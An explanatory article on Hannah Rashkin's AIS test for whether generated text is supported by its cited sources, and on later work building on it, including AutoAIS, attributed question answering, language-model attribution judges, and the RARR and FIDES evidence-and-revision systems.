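# How Hannah Rashkin's AIS standard shaped later attribution and hallucination evaluation

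## What the AIS test asks and how people apply it

Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) is a test for text generated by a language model. It applies when a system names a source for a statement, such as a web page, a news article or a table. The statement passes if a reader would agree that it holds "according to" that source. This kind of support is called attribution. Researchers use the test to measure hallucination, here meaning fluent statements that the source does not support.

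Ten researchers at Google devised the AIS test. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* and tried it on four datasets. *Computational Linguistics* published the final version of the paper as Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023). Hannah Rashkin, the first author, works on natural language processing and completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of Washington in 2020. She and Vitaly Nikolaev led the study with human annotators, and Nikolaev and four others led the work on the definition.

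### How researchers measured hallucination before AIS

Around 2020, each branch of text generation had its own way of counting unsupported statements. For summarization, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark every stretch of words the source article did not support. The annotators labelled a stretch "intrinsic" if it garbled material from the article and "extrinsic" if it added material from elsewhere.

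*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) used human raters and three automatic signals to assess dialogue replies: whether the reply avoided the first person, what share of its words also occurred in the evidence, and whether an entailment model (a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another) classified the reply as implied by the evidence. In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to judge whole sentences describing Wikipedia tables. A sentence counted as faithful only if every piece of information in it had support from either the table or one of the reference descriptions that people had prepared for it.

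Researchers could not compare the resulting numbers across tasks, even though the fault was much the same in each. Rashkin and colleagues add that terminology varied from paper to paper and that detailed annotation instructions were often unavailable. Automatic metrics did not solve the problem. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), which Rashkin wrote with Nouha Dziri, Tal Linzen and David Reitter, found that existing metrics relied heavily on word overlap and misranked replies that paraphrased their source.

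### The definition

The definition begins with the "standalone proposition", a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time of speaking is known. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies because the date of speaking determines what "15 years ago" means. "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails because it doesn't specify when he was that age.

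Sentences in conversation are rarely so complete. In the paper's running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". That reply is not a standalone proposition, but its meaning is clear in context, and one can write it out in full: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Linguists call such a paraphrase an explicature. It has to make sense without the preceding conversation and be true under exactly the same conditions as the original sentence was in context.

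Let s be the system's sentence, c its context (the preceding conversation together with the time t), E(c, s) its explicature, and P the source material. The sentence is attributable to identified sources if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies P, one or more parts of some larger body of material, along with s.
2. The sentence s is interpretable in the context c.
3. The explicature E(c, s) is a standalone proposition.
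4. A generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to P, E(c, s)", reading it relative to the time t.

A statement without a source fails the first condition, even if it is true. A reply such as "the band was The Beatles" to the question about Harrison's age fails the second, because a reader cannot tell which band the system means. If the system adds "Have you heard that album?", the meaning is clear, but the addition fails the third condition because its explicature is a question.

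The fourth condition is the most important. Suppose the system cites a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's dates as 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001 and the release date of his debut solo album, "Wonderwall Music", as November 1968. The paragraph does not give his age at the release, but 1968 minus 1943 is 25, and his birthday had already passed by November. A hearer can therefore properly affirm that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. AIS allows statements that can be inferred from the source, even if they do not appear there explicitly.

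Deciding how much inference to allow is harder. Even here the hearer must assume that "his" album means Harrison's. Rashkin and colleagues give a harder case, in which a source lists three films' running times as 178, 179 and 201 minutes and the system states that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the statement a reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the theatrical editions. The "generic hearer" is an idealization, and real annotators differ in what they know. The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" lets whoever runs the evaluation decide how strict to be.

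### The two annotation stages

Annotators answer two yes-or-no questions and do not need to learn the formal definition. They first see the output and any preceding conversation, but not the source, and decide whether they can interpret all of the information in the output. The interface shows them the source only if they answer yes. They then decide whether the source fully supports all of that information, using the "according to" phrasing as a guide. The instructions also use a journalist's idea of accuracy, which is whether the source's writer would accept the output as a fair account of the source.

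Annotators don't see the source at first because people tend to read unclear language charitably. With the document in view, they can fill in a vague pronoun or a missing name without noticing. One example in the instructions is a summary that gives "the magnitude" as 7.9 without mentioning where the earthquake happened, or even that there was one. An annotator with the article open would be unlikely to notice how unclear this is to a reader who has only the summary.

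At the second stage, a single unsupported detail fails the whole output. In another example from the instructions, a user asks when the New York subway opened, and the source gives the year 1904. The response "the subway was first opened in 1904" passes. The response "the subway was first opened in late 1904" fails even though the year is correct. To pass, the statement "according to the document, the subway opened in late 1904" would have to be true, and the document does not specify which part of the year.

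Judging a summary as a whole, rather than phrase by phrase as Maynez's annotators did, can also catch errors that arise when phrases are combined. Two phrases may each have support but mislead together, for instance when a summary reverses the order of events or a pronoun refers to the wrong person. However, the resulting score is coarse because one unsupported adjective counts the same as a wholly invented answer, which matters for the later debate about partial support.

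Rashkin and colleagues also tested three variants of their design on 200 news summaries. New groups of annotators judged the summaries without the interpretability question, on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, or sentence by sentence. All three variants ranked the models in the same order as the original design. On the 50 summaries that two of the authors had judged as experts, no variant agreed with the experts significantly more or less often than the original did. The two-stage design is therefore one of several that work, at least for comparing models.

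### Results on four datasets

For the main study, nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics, rated 200 outputs from each model. Five of them judged each output, and the majority rating was final. Their agreement ranged from moderate to good. Annotators could also flag an item as unfit for rating, for example because the text was corrupted or only a specialist could follow the source.

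Two of the datasets contain conversations in which a system answers from a document. QReCC consists of question-and-answer exchanges, and in Wizard of Wikipedia one person chats with another who can look things up. CNN/DM pairs news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with summaries, and ToTTo supplies the tables. The annotators also rated each dataset's reference texts, the answers and summaries that serve as correct examples for models to imitate. The table shows selected results, and its AIS column counts only outputs that passed the first stage.

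| Dataset | Output | Interpretable (%) | AIS (% of interpretable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Small T5, fine-tuned, with document | 99.0 | 87.9 |
| QReCC | Small T5, fine-tuned, without document | 57.8 | 25.2 |
| QReCC | References | 99.0 | 87.8 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 with faithfulness controls | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 without controls | 98.4 | 39.8 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | References | 100.0 | 15.6 |
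| CNN/DM | MatchSum, which copies sentences | 90.0 | 99.4 |
| CNN/DM | BigBird, which writes new ones | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| CNN/DM | References | 86.0 | 54.1 |
| ToTTo | Small T5 | 86.5 | 88.6 |
| ToTTo | References | 83.9 | 91.0 |

To check the AIS test itself, the researchers compared two versions of T5, a Google language model, that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on QReCC. One version saw the source document when answering, and the other saw only the conversation. If AIS measures use of the source, the version without the document should score badly, and it did. Its small and base sizes scored 25.2% and 21.8%, compared with 87.9% and 87.2% with the document.

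The AIS score covers only the answers that annotators could interpret. A small T5 that was given the document but not fine-tuned scored 82.6%, close to the fine-tuned model. But annotators could interpret only 43.0% of its answers, so roughly 36% of all its answers passed both stages.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the system from Rashkin's earlier dialogue paper scored highest, at 92.4%. Rashkin and colleagues had trained it on human replies, each preceded by tags recording whether the reply used the first person, how closely its wording matched the evidence, and whether an entailment model judged that it followed from the evidence. When the system generated a reply, they set all the tags to the faithful values. They could also make it sample again, up to ten times, until a reply met all three criteria. The high score was expected, since they had built the system to stay faithful to the evidence.

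The human replies in the same dataset scored only 15.6%, even though the researchers had picked only turns that followed a question, to avoid chit-chat. The people who wrote the replies had documents to draw on but were free to add their own thoughts and experiences. One of them, asked about Kentucky, correctly placed the state in the east south-central region and added that their parents came from there, which no document could support. The earlier paper had already found signs of this in the training portion, where 44% of the replies used the first person and the entailment model judged only 23% to follow from the evidence.

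Only 54.1% of the interpretable reference summaries for the news articles passed. These references come from bullet-point highlights that journalists wrote to accompany the articles, and they sometimes include facts that the articles leave out. One, for a story about a football trial, adds that the club, Blackpool, was bottom of its division. The journalist probably assumed that readers of the sports pages knew this. Maynez and colleagues had found a similar problem in the BBC data, where 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries contained material that the article did not support.

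These scores show that even "gold" references can contain claims their sources do not support. A model that learns to imitate such references learns to add unsupported content, and a metric based on similarity to them gives higher scores for the same additions. Rashkin and colleagues hypothesize that the writers added this content because nobody had told them to stay within the documents. ToTTo supports this hypothesis. Parikh and colleagues started from existing Wikipedia sentences and had annotators delete every phrase that the table did not support, which changed 85.3% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 to 15.9 words and punctuation marks. Those references scored 91.0%. The gap is large, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

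### What the test leaves out

AIS tests whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true, so an accurate report of a false source passes and a true statement that goes beyond its source fails. The Blackpool summary, for instance, may have been correct about the league table. Maynez and colleagues had been more lenient, arguing that a summary may add background knowledge if it is true. In a second round they let annotators consult Wikipedia or Google, and counting true additions as acceptable raised their best system's share of acceptable summaries from 26.9% to 34.7%. The rise was modest because more than 90% of that system's hallucinations were false.

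The AIS instructions tell annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and leave that to a separate evaluation. Rashkin and colleagues therefore describe checking against a known source as necessary but not sufficient to ensure the quality of generated text.

The AIS test also doesn't measure relevance. When asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place, one system listed the leading bands and gave no date, but its answer passed because the source supported the list. The test doesn't penalize copying either, as MatchSum's 99.4% score shows. PLEDGE, a later dialogue framework in Google Research's *Hannah Rashkin* publication list, treats attribution and responding specifically to the other speaker as goals that often compete.

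The test applies only to statements, not to commands or to questions that presuppose nothing, because no source can support those. The researchers did not examine systems designed for small talk, where strict attribution may be the wrong aim. They also left open how to score only the informative part of what a system says when it mixes conversation with information.

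## Automatic AIS and attributed question answering

### What human judgment costs

Human AIS ratings are slow. By the end of the study by Rashkin and colleagues, when the annotators knew the task well, a judgment took an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer, 194 seconds for a description of a table and 264 seconds for a news summary. At that pace, five ratings for each of 1,000 summaries take about 367 hours, and a team comparing ten versions of a model needs ten times as many. Training takes more time. In the pilot round, where annotators also wrote down their reasons, a summary took more than 11 minutes.

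The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On the attribution question, alpha ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia. Agreement with the two authors who acted as experts was lower, at 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for QReCC answers.

An automatic score has to match human judgments, and people do not fully agree on those. Names caused many of the disagreements. One answer stated that Ann Veneman had received an award from the University of California, Davis. The source mentioned the award but called the recipient only "she" and "Veneman", and the annotators split three to two against the answer. The experts were usually stricter than the annotators, especially about whether summaries made sense on their own. They rejected a summary that the annotators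 had accepted, about a television presenter who "missed out the letter 'c' when he scrawled the word on a whiteboard", presumably because the summary never gives the word.

### How AutoAIS works

AutoAIS replaces human annotators with an entailment model. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *RARR* to speed up work on a system that finds evidence for generated text and revises the text to fit. The idea is that entailment models already estimate whether a statement follows from a source, which is nearly the same as whether the statement is true according to that source.

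AutoAIS gives a model two texts, the source as the premise and the generated statement as the hypothesis. The model is a T5 with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned to output "1" if the hypothesis follows from the premise and "0" otherwise. The score is the probability the model gives to "1". A short answer with one source counts as attributable if its score is 0.5 or more.

Longer texts need more steps. Gao and colleagues split the text into sentences and use another T5 model to rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. This is an automatic stand-in for the explicature: "he is played by Bill Hayes" should become a sentence that names the character and the show. The entailment model then compares every sentence with every snippet of evidence. Each sentence keeps its highest score, and the average of these is the score for the text. If y is the text, A the set of snippets, and NLI(e, s)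 the probability that snippet e entails sentence s, then:

AutoAIS(y, A) = average over all s in y of [ maximum over all e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

Suppose an answer has two sentences and the system supplies two snippets. The first sentence scores 0.9 and 0.2 against them, and the second scores 0.1 and 0.3. AutoAIS averages each sentence's higher score, 0.9 and 0.3, to give the answer 0.6. Annotators who accept the first sentence and reject the second would give it 0.5, because they score each sentence as either 1 or 0, while AutoAIS gives the unsupported sentence partial credit.

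Because only the maximum score counts, a sentence that needs two snippets together may score poorly if neither supports it alone. A snippet that contradicts the sentence does not lower the score as long as another snippet supports it, a rule that Gao and colleagues describe as "permissive".

The entailment model came from *TRUE* (2022), in which Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues tested how well 12 automatic metrics detect unsupported text. They converted 11 datasets of human judgments to the same yes-or-no label and measured the chance that a metric scores a random supported text above a random unsupported one, so guessing would give 50%. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model averaged 81.5%, compared with 63.8% for word overlap. It did worse when the source was longer than about 200 words, and it missed subtle errors. For example, given a source that calls "philately" the English version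 of a French word, it classified the claim that the word "is actually a french word" as supported.

AutoAIS uses a newer version of this model with different training data, so the 81.5% is only a rough guide to its accuracy. Better training data may not improve a model this large by much. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated about 685,000 artificial examples in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. Compared with the best existing training set, training on these examples improved results on the TRUE datasets by about 7% for a small T5, but by only about 2% for the 11-billion-parameter T5.

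### Attributed question answering

In December 2022 another Google team used both the human test and AutoAIS to compare ways of building systems that cite their sources. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines a task in which a system takes a question and returns an answer with a pointer to one passage that supports it. For example, a system asked for the order of the Netflix Marvel shows should list them and point to a Wikipedia paragraph that gives their dates.

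The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and the passages were paragraphs from an October 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Five raters applied the two AIS questions to each answer and its passage. A system's score is the share of Natural Questions items for which most raters answered yes to both AIS questions.

Exact match, the usual way to grade question answering, checks whether the answer is the same string as a reference answer. It marks a good answer wrong if the wording differs, if the reference is out of date or if the question has several valid answers. Raters given a passage don't need a reference answer, and they don't have to search for evidence or decide what is true of the world.

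Bohnet and colleagues tested three basic designs and a cheaper version of one of them:

- **Retrieve-then-read.** The system searches for passages using the question, ranks them and writes an answer from the top one, which it then cites. The best version wrote its answers with a T5 of 3 billion parameters.
- **Post-hoc retrieval.** PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, answers from memory. The system then searches with the question and answer together and cites the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer.
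- **Low-resource.** This is post-hoc retrieval with keyword search in place of a trained search model, and it needs only 64 example questions.
- **Model as retriever.** A fine-tuned PaLM produces both an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page, and keyword search picks a paragraph from that page.

The table shows the best system of each kind. The human scores come from 1,000 randomly chosen questions and have standard errors of about 1.5 points.

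| System | Exact match (%) | AutoAIS (%) | Human AIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Low-resource | 39.5 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Model as retriever | 50.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

Retrieve-then-read won by ten points with a far smaller language model, although it needed the full Natural Questions training set. The model-as-retriever system had the highest exact match of the four but the lowest AIS, because it often answered correctly without providing a passage that supported the answer.

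Two other versions of retrieve-then-read show how much the choice of cited passage affects attribution. Both generated their answers from the same 50 passages and had the same exact-match score, 53.3%. Raters found 51.0% of answers attributable when the system cited the top-ranked passage, and 63.3% when it cited the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer.

### How closely AutoAIS follows human ratings

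Across all the systems that people rated, AutoAIS had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with human AIS, compared with 0.45 for exact match. On single answers, the correlation between AutoAIS and the raters was much lower and varied from system to system. The correlation across systems can still be high because wrong verdicts in both directions partly cancel out over hundreds of questions. Bohnet and colleagues therefore recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems during development but warn against relying heavily on individual scores. Honovich and colleagues had made a similar point in *TRUE*, where they tested metrics on single examples because a correlation across systems does not show how often a metric is wrong about a particular text.

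AutoAIS is also less reliable as a measure once a system uses it to choose its citations. Bohnet and colleagues had two systems cite whichever of 50 passages scored highest on AutoAIS. Human AIS rose from 65.5% to 71.4% for retrieve-then-read and from 55.6% to 59.0% for post-hoc retrieval, but raters scored both systems lower than their AutoAIS predicted. Picking the highest score out of 50 favours passages that the entailment model overrates as well as good ones. The researchers reported only human scores for these two systems and advised others to keep choosing citations with AutoAIS separate from evaluating with it.

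Even without such selection, the automatic score can be far above or below the human score. In *RARR*, PaLM's answers score 45.6 on AutoAIS before any editing, but 35.4 with human raters. When Gao and colleagues took the evidence for the same answers from LaMDA, a Google dialogue system that runs its own searches, the scores were 39.5 and 18.3. They found a correlation of 0.74 between AutoAIS and individual human labels, and noted that AutoAIS tended to pass sentences that people had rejected. In the question-answering study, by contrast, the low-resource system's AutoAIS score was almost seven points below its human score.

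In the full results of that study, AutoAIS scored every system with keyword search two to seven points lower than people did, while for systems with a trained search model the gap was never much above three points. This difference can distort comparisons between the two kinds of system. When the researchers kept the low-resource system's answers but replaced keyword search with the trained model, AutoAIS rose by 8.2 points and human AIS by only 3.3. A developer who relied on the automatic score would have picked the better system but overestimated the gain by about five points.

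### Language models as judges

These results date from 2022. Since then, many researchers have replaced the entailment model with a language-model judge, a general model prompted to decide whether a source supports a text. In an early test, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging answers from Microsoft's New Bing. They cautioned that New Bing ran on GPT-4, so the model was in effect evaluating its own output.

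At first the larger models had no clear advantage. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined data from seven earlier studies into a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes and is about 50 for random guessing. On the three datasets reserved for testing generalization, the TRUE entailment model averaged 80.5 and GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, averaged 78.9. On the other four, TRUE averaged 72.2 and GPT-4 73.3. Both did badly on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, where TRUE scored 54.5 and GPT-4 59.2. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the benchmark's training data brought its score only to around 80.

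Li and colleagues then examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two-thirds of them, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 27% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page and the model had seen only an excerpt. Those errors are weak evidence of the model's ability, since the label may depend on text it never received.

A much larger comparison came from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied answers from 45 systems that retrieve documents and cite them. For each sentence, a NIST assessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the first cited passage gave full, partial or no support. GPT-4o's prompt suggests a test taken almost unchanged from AIS,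 which is to ask whether it is accurate to say "according to the citation" followed by the statement.

On 22 topics the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of 6,742 sentences. Given how often each used each label, they would have matched on about 34% by chance. The assessors found no support in 35% of cases, and GPT-4o in only 18%. On another 14 topics the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%, though some of them may have deferred to it. As with AutoAIS, agreement was higher on the scores of whole systems than on single verdicts. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was above 0.79.

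Another person re-judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On the 22 topics, this person's label matched GPT-4o's in 51% of cases and the original assessor's in 31%, which weakens the case that GPT-4o was too lenient. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had accepted claims that the passage did not contain, perhaps because they knew the subject. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence or labelling a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. One extra judge, looking only at disputed cases, cannot establish how accurate GPT-4o is overall. But the results do show that a single human label is an unreliable standard for judging GPT-4o, which is a reason to keep the five raters of the original AIS design.

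Studies from 2026 report anything from near-human agreement to frequent error. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports some of the best results. Two annotators and a DeepSeek model graded 70 medical claims against word-for-word quotes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does, was 0.85 between the two annotators, and 0.86 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. Whenever the model differed from an annotator, it gave the lower grade. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports similar figures, 0.79 to 0.88, for a small OpenAI model that sorted citations from AI search tools into categories.

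Language-model judges do worse on longer, less tidy material. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from long AI-written answers and agreed with a language-model judge only 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Agreement rose to 75% when the team left out one system whose claims were hard to understand. AIS addresses this problem by having raters first judge whether a claim is interpretable, a step missing from the TREC prompt.

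More capable judges have not removed the difficulty. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 independently labelled 160 items from AttributionBench, 40 from each of four datasets. Their labels could stand in for human labels only on the easiest dataset, which has short factual answers. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a majority vote among several judges does not solve the problem either, because judges differ in how much support they require and the vote only produces another unchecked threshold. The paper instead calibrates its scores against a set of trusted labels and estimates the remaining error.

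## RARR: finding evidence and revising the text

Rashkin and colleagues designed AIS to score text that a system had already produced, and Gao and colleagues made a high AIS score the goal of editing such text. Their system, RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), takes a passage from any language model, searches the web for evidence and edits the passage where the evidence contradicts it. The model that wrote the passage needs no retraining. In their acknowledgments, Gao and colleagues thank two AIS authors, Vitaly Nikolaev and David Reitter, for help in using the test.

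### How RARR works

PaLM does most of the work, guided by prompts that each contain a few worked examples. One example is a short passage about the nose. It states that the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, that during sleep this happens about every 45 minutes, that the purpose is to prevent a buildup of mucus, and that the process is called the nasal cycle. RARR handles such a passage in five steps:

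1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking. The example has four, one of which asks how often the nostrils switch. RARR runs this step three times and pools the questions so that it misses fewer points.
2. For each question, RARR retrieves five web pages through Google Search. It cuts them into overlapping snippets of four sentences and keeps the one that a separate model scores as most relevant to the question.
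3. PaLM writes down the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the snippet implies, then decides whether they agree. Here the snippet describes a small 2016 study that found a switch about every two hours, so they disagree.
4. Only if they disagree does PaLM identify the faulty words and rewrite the passage, changing as little as possible. In the example "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours" and everything else stays.
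5. RARR rejects the edit if it changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text.

RARR repeats steps 3 to 5 for every snippet, each time working on the latest version of the passage. It then attaches a report of at most five snippets. To choose them, it scores every possible set by finding the set's most relevant snippet for each question and adding up those relevance scores, then picks the set with the highest total.

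The check in step 3 is weaker than the AIS test because it covers only the answer to one question. In the nose example, the corrected sentence is about switching during sleep, but the snippet doesn't mention sleep, so a strict AIS annotator could still reject the sentence.

Even so, the check prevents needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, RARR changed a passage's explanation for the spread of the crown-of-thorns starfish from ocean currents to ballast water. The snippet described ballast water as a major pathway for invasive marine species in general, which did not support the change.

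Searching with questions also improves RARR's performance. On PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, full RARR raised the AutoAIS score from 45.6 to 54.9. Using the whole passage as a single search query raised the score only from 45.4 to 47.2, because the search results seldom addressed the doubtful details.

### Scoring attribution and preservation

The original AIS test rates an output as a whole, so an editor that fixed three of a passage's four faulty sentences would get no credit. Gao and colleagues instead had annotators mark each sentence as attributable (1) or not (0), then averaged the scores.

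RARR's instructions include a three-sentence passage saying that the South Carolina Gamecocks won the 2017 US women's college basketball tournament, that the final score was 67–55, and that the championship game was in Dallas. One snippet reports a South Carolina championship win by that score but doesn't identify the tournament. Another places the last rounds of the 2017 tournament in Dallas. Only the third sentence passes, so the passage scores one third instead of zero. A sentence still fails if any detail in it is unsupported.

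The annotation was also simpler than in the AIS study. Annotators saw the evidence next to the passage from the start and were told to ignore it while they worked out what the passage meant. This removed the AIS study's safeguard against reading the passage too charitably. After a pilot round with three annotators per passage, only one person rated each passage, compared with five in the AIS study.

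Attribution alone is a poor target for a system that edits text. The system could replace the passage with any document it had retrieved and score 100%, because a document always supports itself. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured preservation, which has two parts. The first is intent, for which annotators judged whether the original and the revision gave the same kind and amount of information. They ignored differences in the facts, because correcting facts is the purpose of the edit. A revision scores 1 if it preserves the intent completely and 0 otherwise.

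The second part counts how much of the wording changed. If x is the original, y the revision, and Lev(x, y) the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into y, then:

Preservation(x, y) = Intent(x, y) × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" in a 170-character passage takes seven single-character edits. If annotators agree that the intent is intact, the preservation score is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96.

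The overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution A and preservation P, which is 2AP / (A + P). Unlike an ordinary average, it stays low if either score is low.

### Results with human raters

The main test used 150 passages from each of three sources: PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, PaLM's step-by-step reasoning on StrategyQA (a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts), and LaMDA's replies in QReCC conversations. Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two other editors, EFEC and LaMDA. EFEC is a T5 model that James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos had fine-tuned to correct claims using evidence from Wikipedia. In this test, it received the snippets RARR had found. LaMDA normally drafts a reply, searches and revises, so the researchers gave it each passage as its draft.

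| Passages | Editor | AIS before (%) | AIS after (%) | Preservation (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| StrategyQA | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| StrategyQA | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
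| QReCC | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| QReCC | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |

The "before" column gives the share of sentences that the retrieved evidence supported before any editing. LaMDA's figures differ because it did its own searches.

EFEC achieved higher attribution than RARR on all three datasets, but only by discarding much of the text. It was trained on single sentences and often cut a passage down to one. Given a passage about an Indian pay commission, EFEC kept only the year the commission was created, while RARR kept the whole passage and corrected the date of the commission's report from 2016 to 2015. On Natural Questions, RARR scored 43.4 for attribution and 83.1 for preservation of the original text, while EFEC scored 48.3 and 10.4. The overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, was 57.0 for RARR and 17.1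 for EFEC.

RARR's lead therefore depends on how much weight preservation is given. Its rule against large edits directly limits how far its preservation score can fall, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that neither competing system was built for this task. They add that a dialogue system, which usually has several acceptable replies, might reasonably accept less preservation in exchange for better attribution.

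To estimate how well an editor could do, the researchers edited 30 of the Natural Questions passages by hand until they judged every sentence attributable. Their edits scored 88% on preservation and 93.6 overall. RARR's preservation score was close, at 83.1%. Nearly all of the gap in the overall score comes from attribution, since more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits.

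### Where the edits go wrong

Some of RARR's edits make a correct passage wrong. One passage stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that showed reruns much later, and changed NBC to MeTV but kept the dates.

In other cases the edit is right but the rest of the passage no longer follows. In one example, the model was asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, and it reasoned that he has five fingers and therefore needs only one. RARR found that he has four fingers and corrected the number, but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough. This may be one reason PaLM's accuracy on StrategyQA fell slightly when it answered from the revised reasoning, even though that reasoning was better supported. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by roughly 5%.

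RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of these claims don't need evidence, such as "Video games require electricity", which is so obvious that web pages rarely state it. Others are hallucinations that RARR should remove. Because RARR edits only when it finds evidence that disagrees with the text, an invented detail that no web page discusses is likely to stay in. On news summaries, which are often about little-known people, searches sometimes returned pages about someone else with the same name, and the AutoAIS score fell from 18.3 to 16.9.

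### FIDES and other successors

RARR looks for evidence after the text is written, while most systems that cite sources retrieve it first. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that 58% of the approaches using external evidence retrieve it before writing and 18% retrieve it afterwards.

*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which keeps RARR's revision stage but changes how the system looks for evidence. Yan and colleagues argue that RARR's questions are sometimes irrelevant and often incomplete. One passage called Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes because of the people living nearby, but one of the questions generated for it was about the mountain's height.

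FIDES splits the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with names, so that "it" becomes "Mount Rainier", much as an explicature would. It then divides each sentence into sub-facts, searches for each one without generating questions, and revises the answer if the evidence conflicts with it. It then pools the snippets for each sentence, so that AutoAIS can mark a sentence as supported when the support comes from two snippets together.

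The tests used 150 questions from each of six datasets: Natural Questions, StrategyQA, WebQSP, Mintaka, HotpotQA and Musique. The last two require a system to combine several facts. Yan and colleagues ran both methods with GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 and two Llama models, but left out Musique for GPT-3.5. They scored recall with the AutoAIS formula and added a precision score, the share of retrieved text that supports at least one sentence. With GPT-3.5, the harmonic mean of the two scores averaged 0.485 for RARR and 0.676 for the other method. With Gemini, the averages were 0.556 and 0.696. The gains over RARR with the Llama models were about 0.13.

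These gains come mostly from finding and grouping evidence rather than from better editing. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, FIDES had a recall of 0.665 before editing and 0.681 after. RARR's edits added more, raising its recall from 0.508 to 0.556. Yan and colleagues classed between 20% and 43.75% of edits as abnormal, depending on the model. Their overall score does not include preservation, so a harmful rewrite lowers it only if the rewrite also reduces support.

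To separate the effects of searching and grouping, the researchers ran a further experiment that kept the pooled evidence and the sentences with names filled in but went back to generating questions. On Natural Questions, this version scored 0.602 overall, between RARR's 0.534 and the full system's 0.714. Under the stricter rule that evidence must support the whole answer, FIDES passed 50.0% of these answers and RARR 34.9%, but on HotpotQA they passed only 20.0% and 16.7%.

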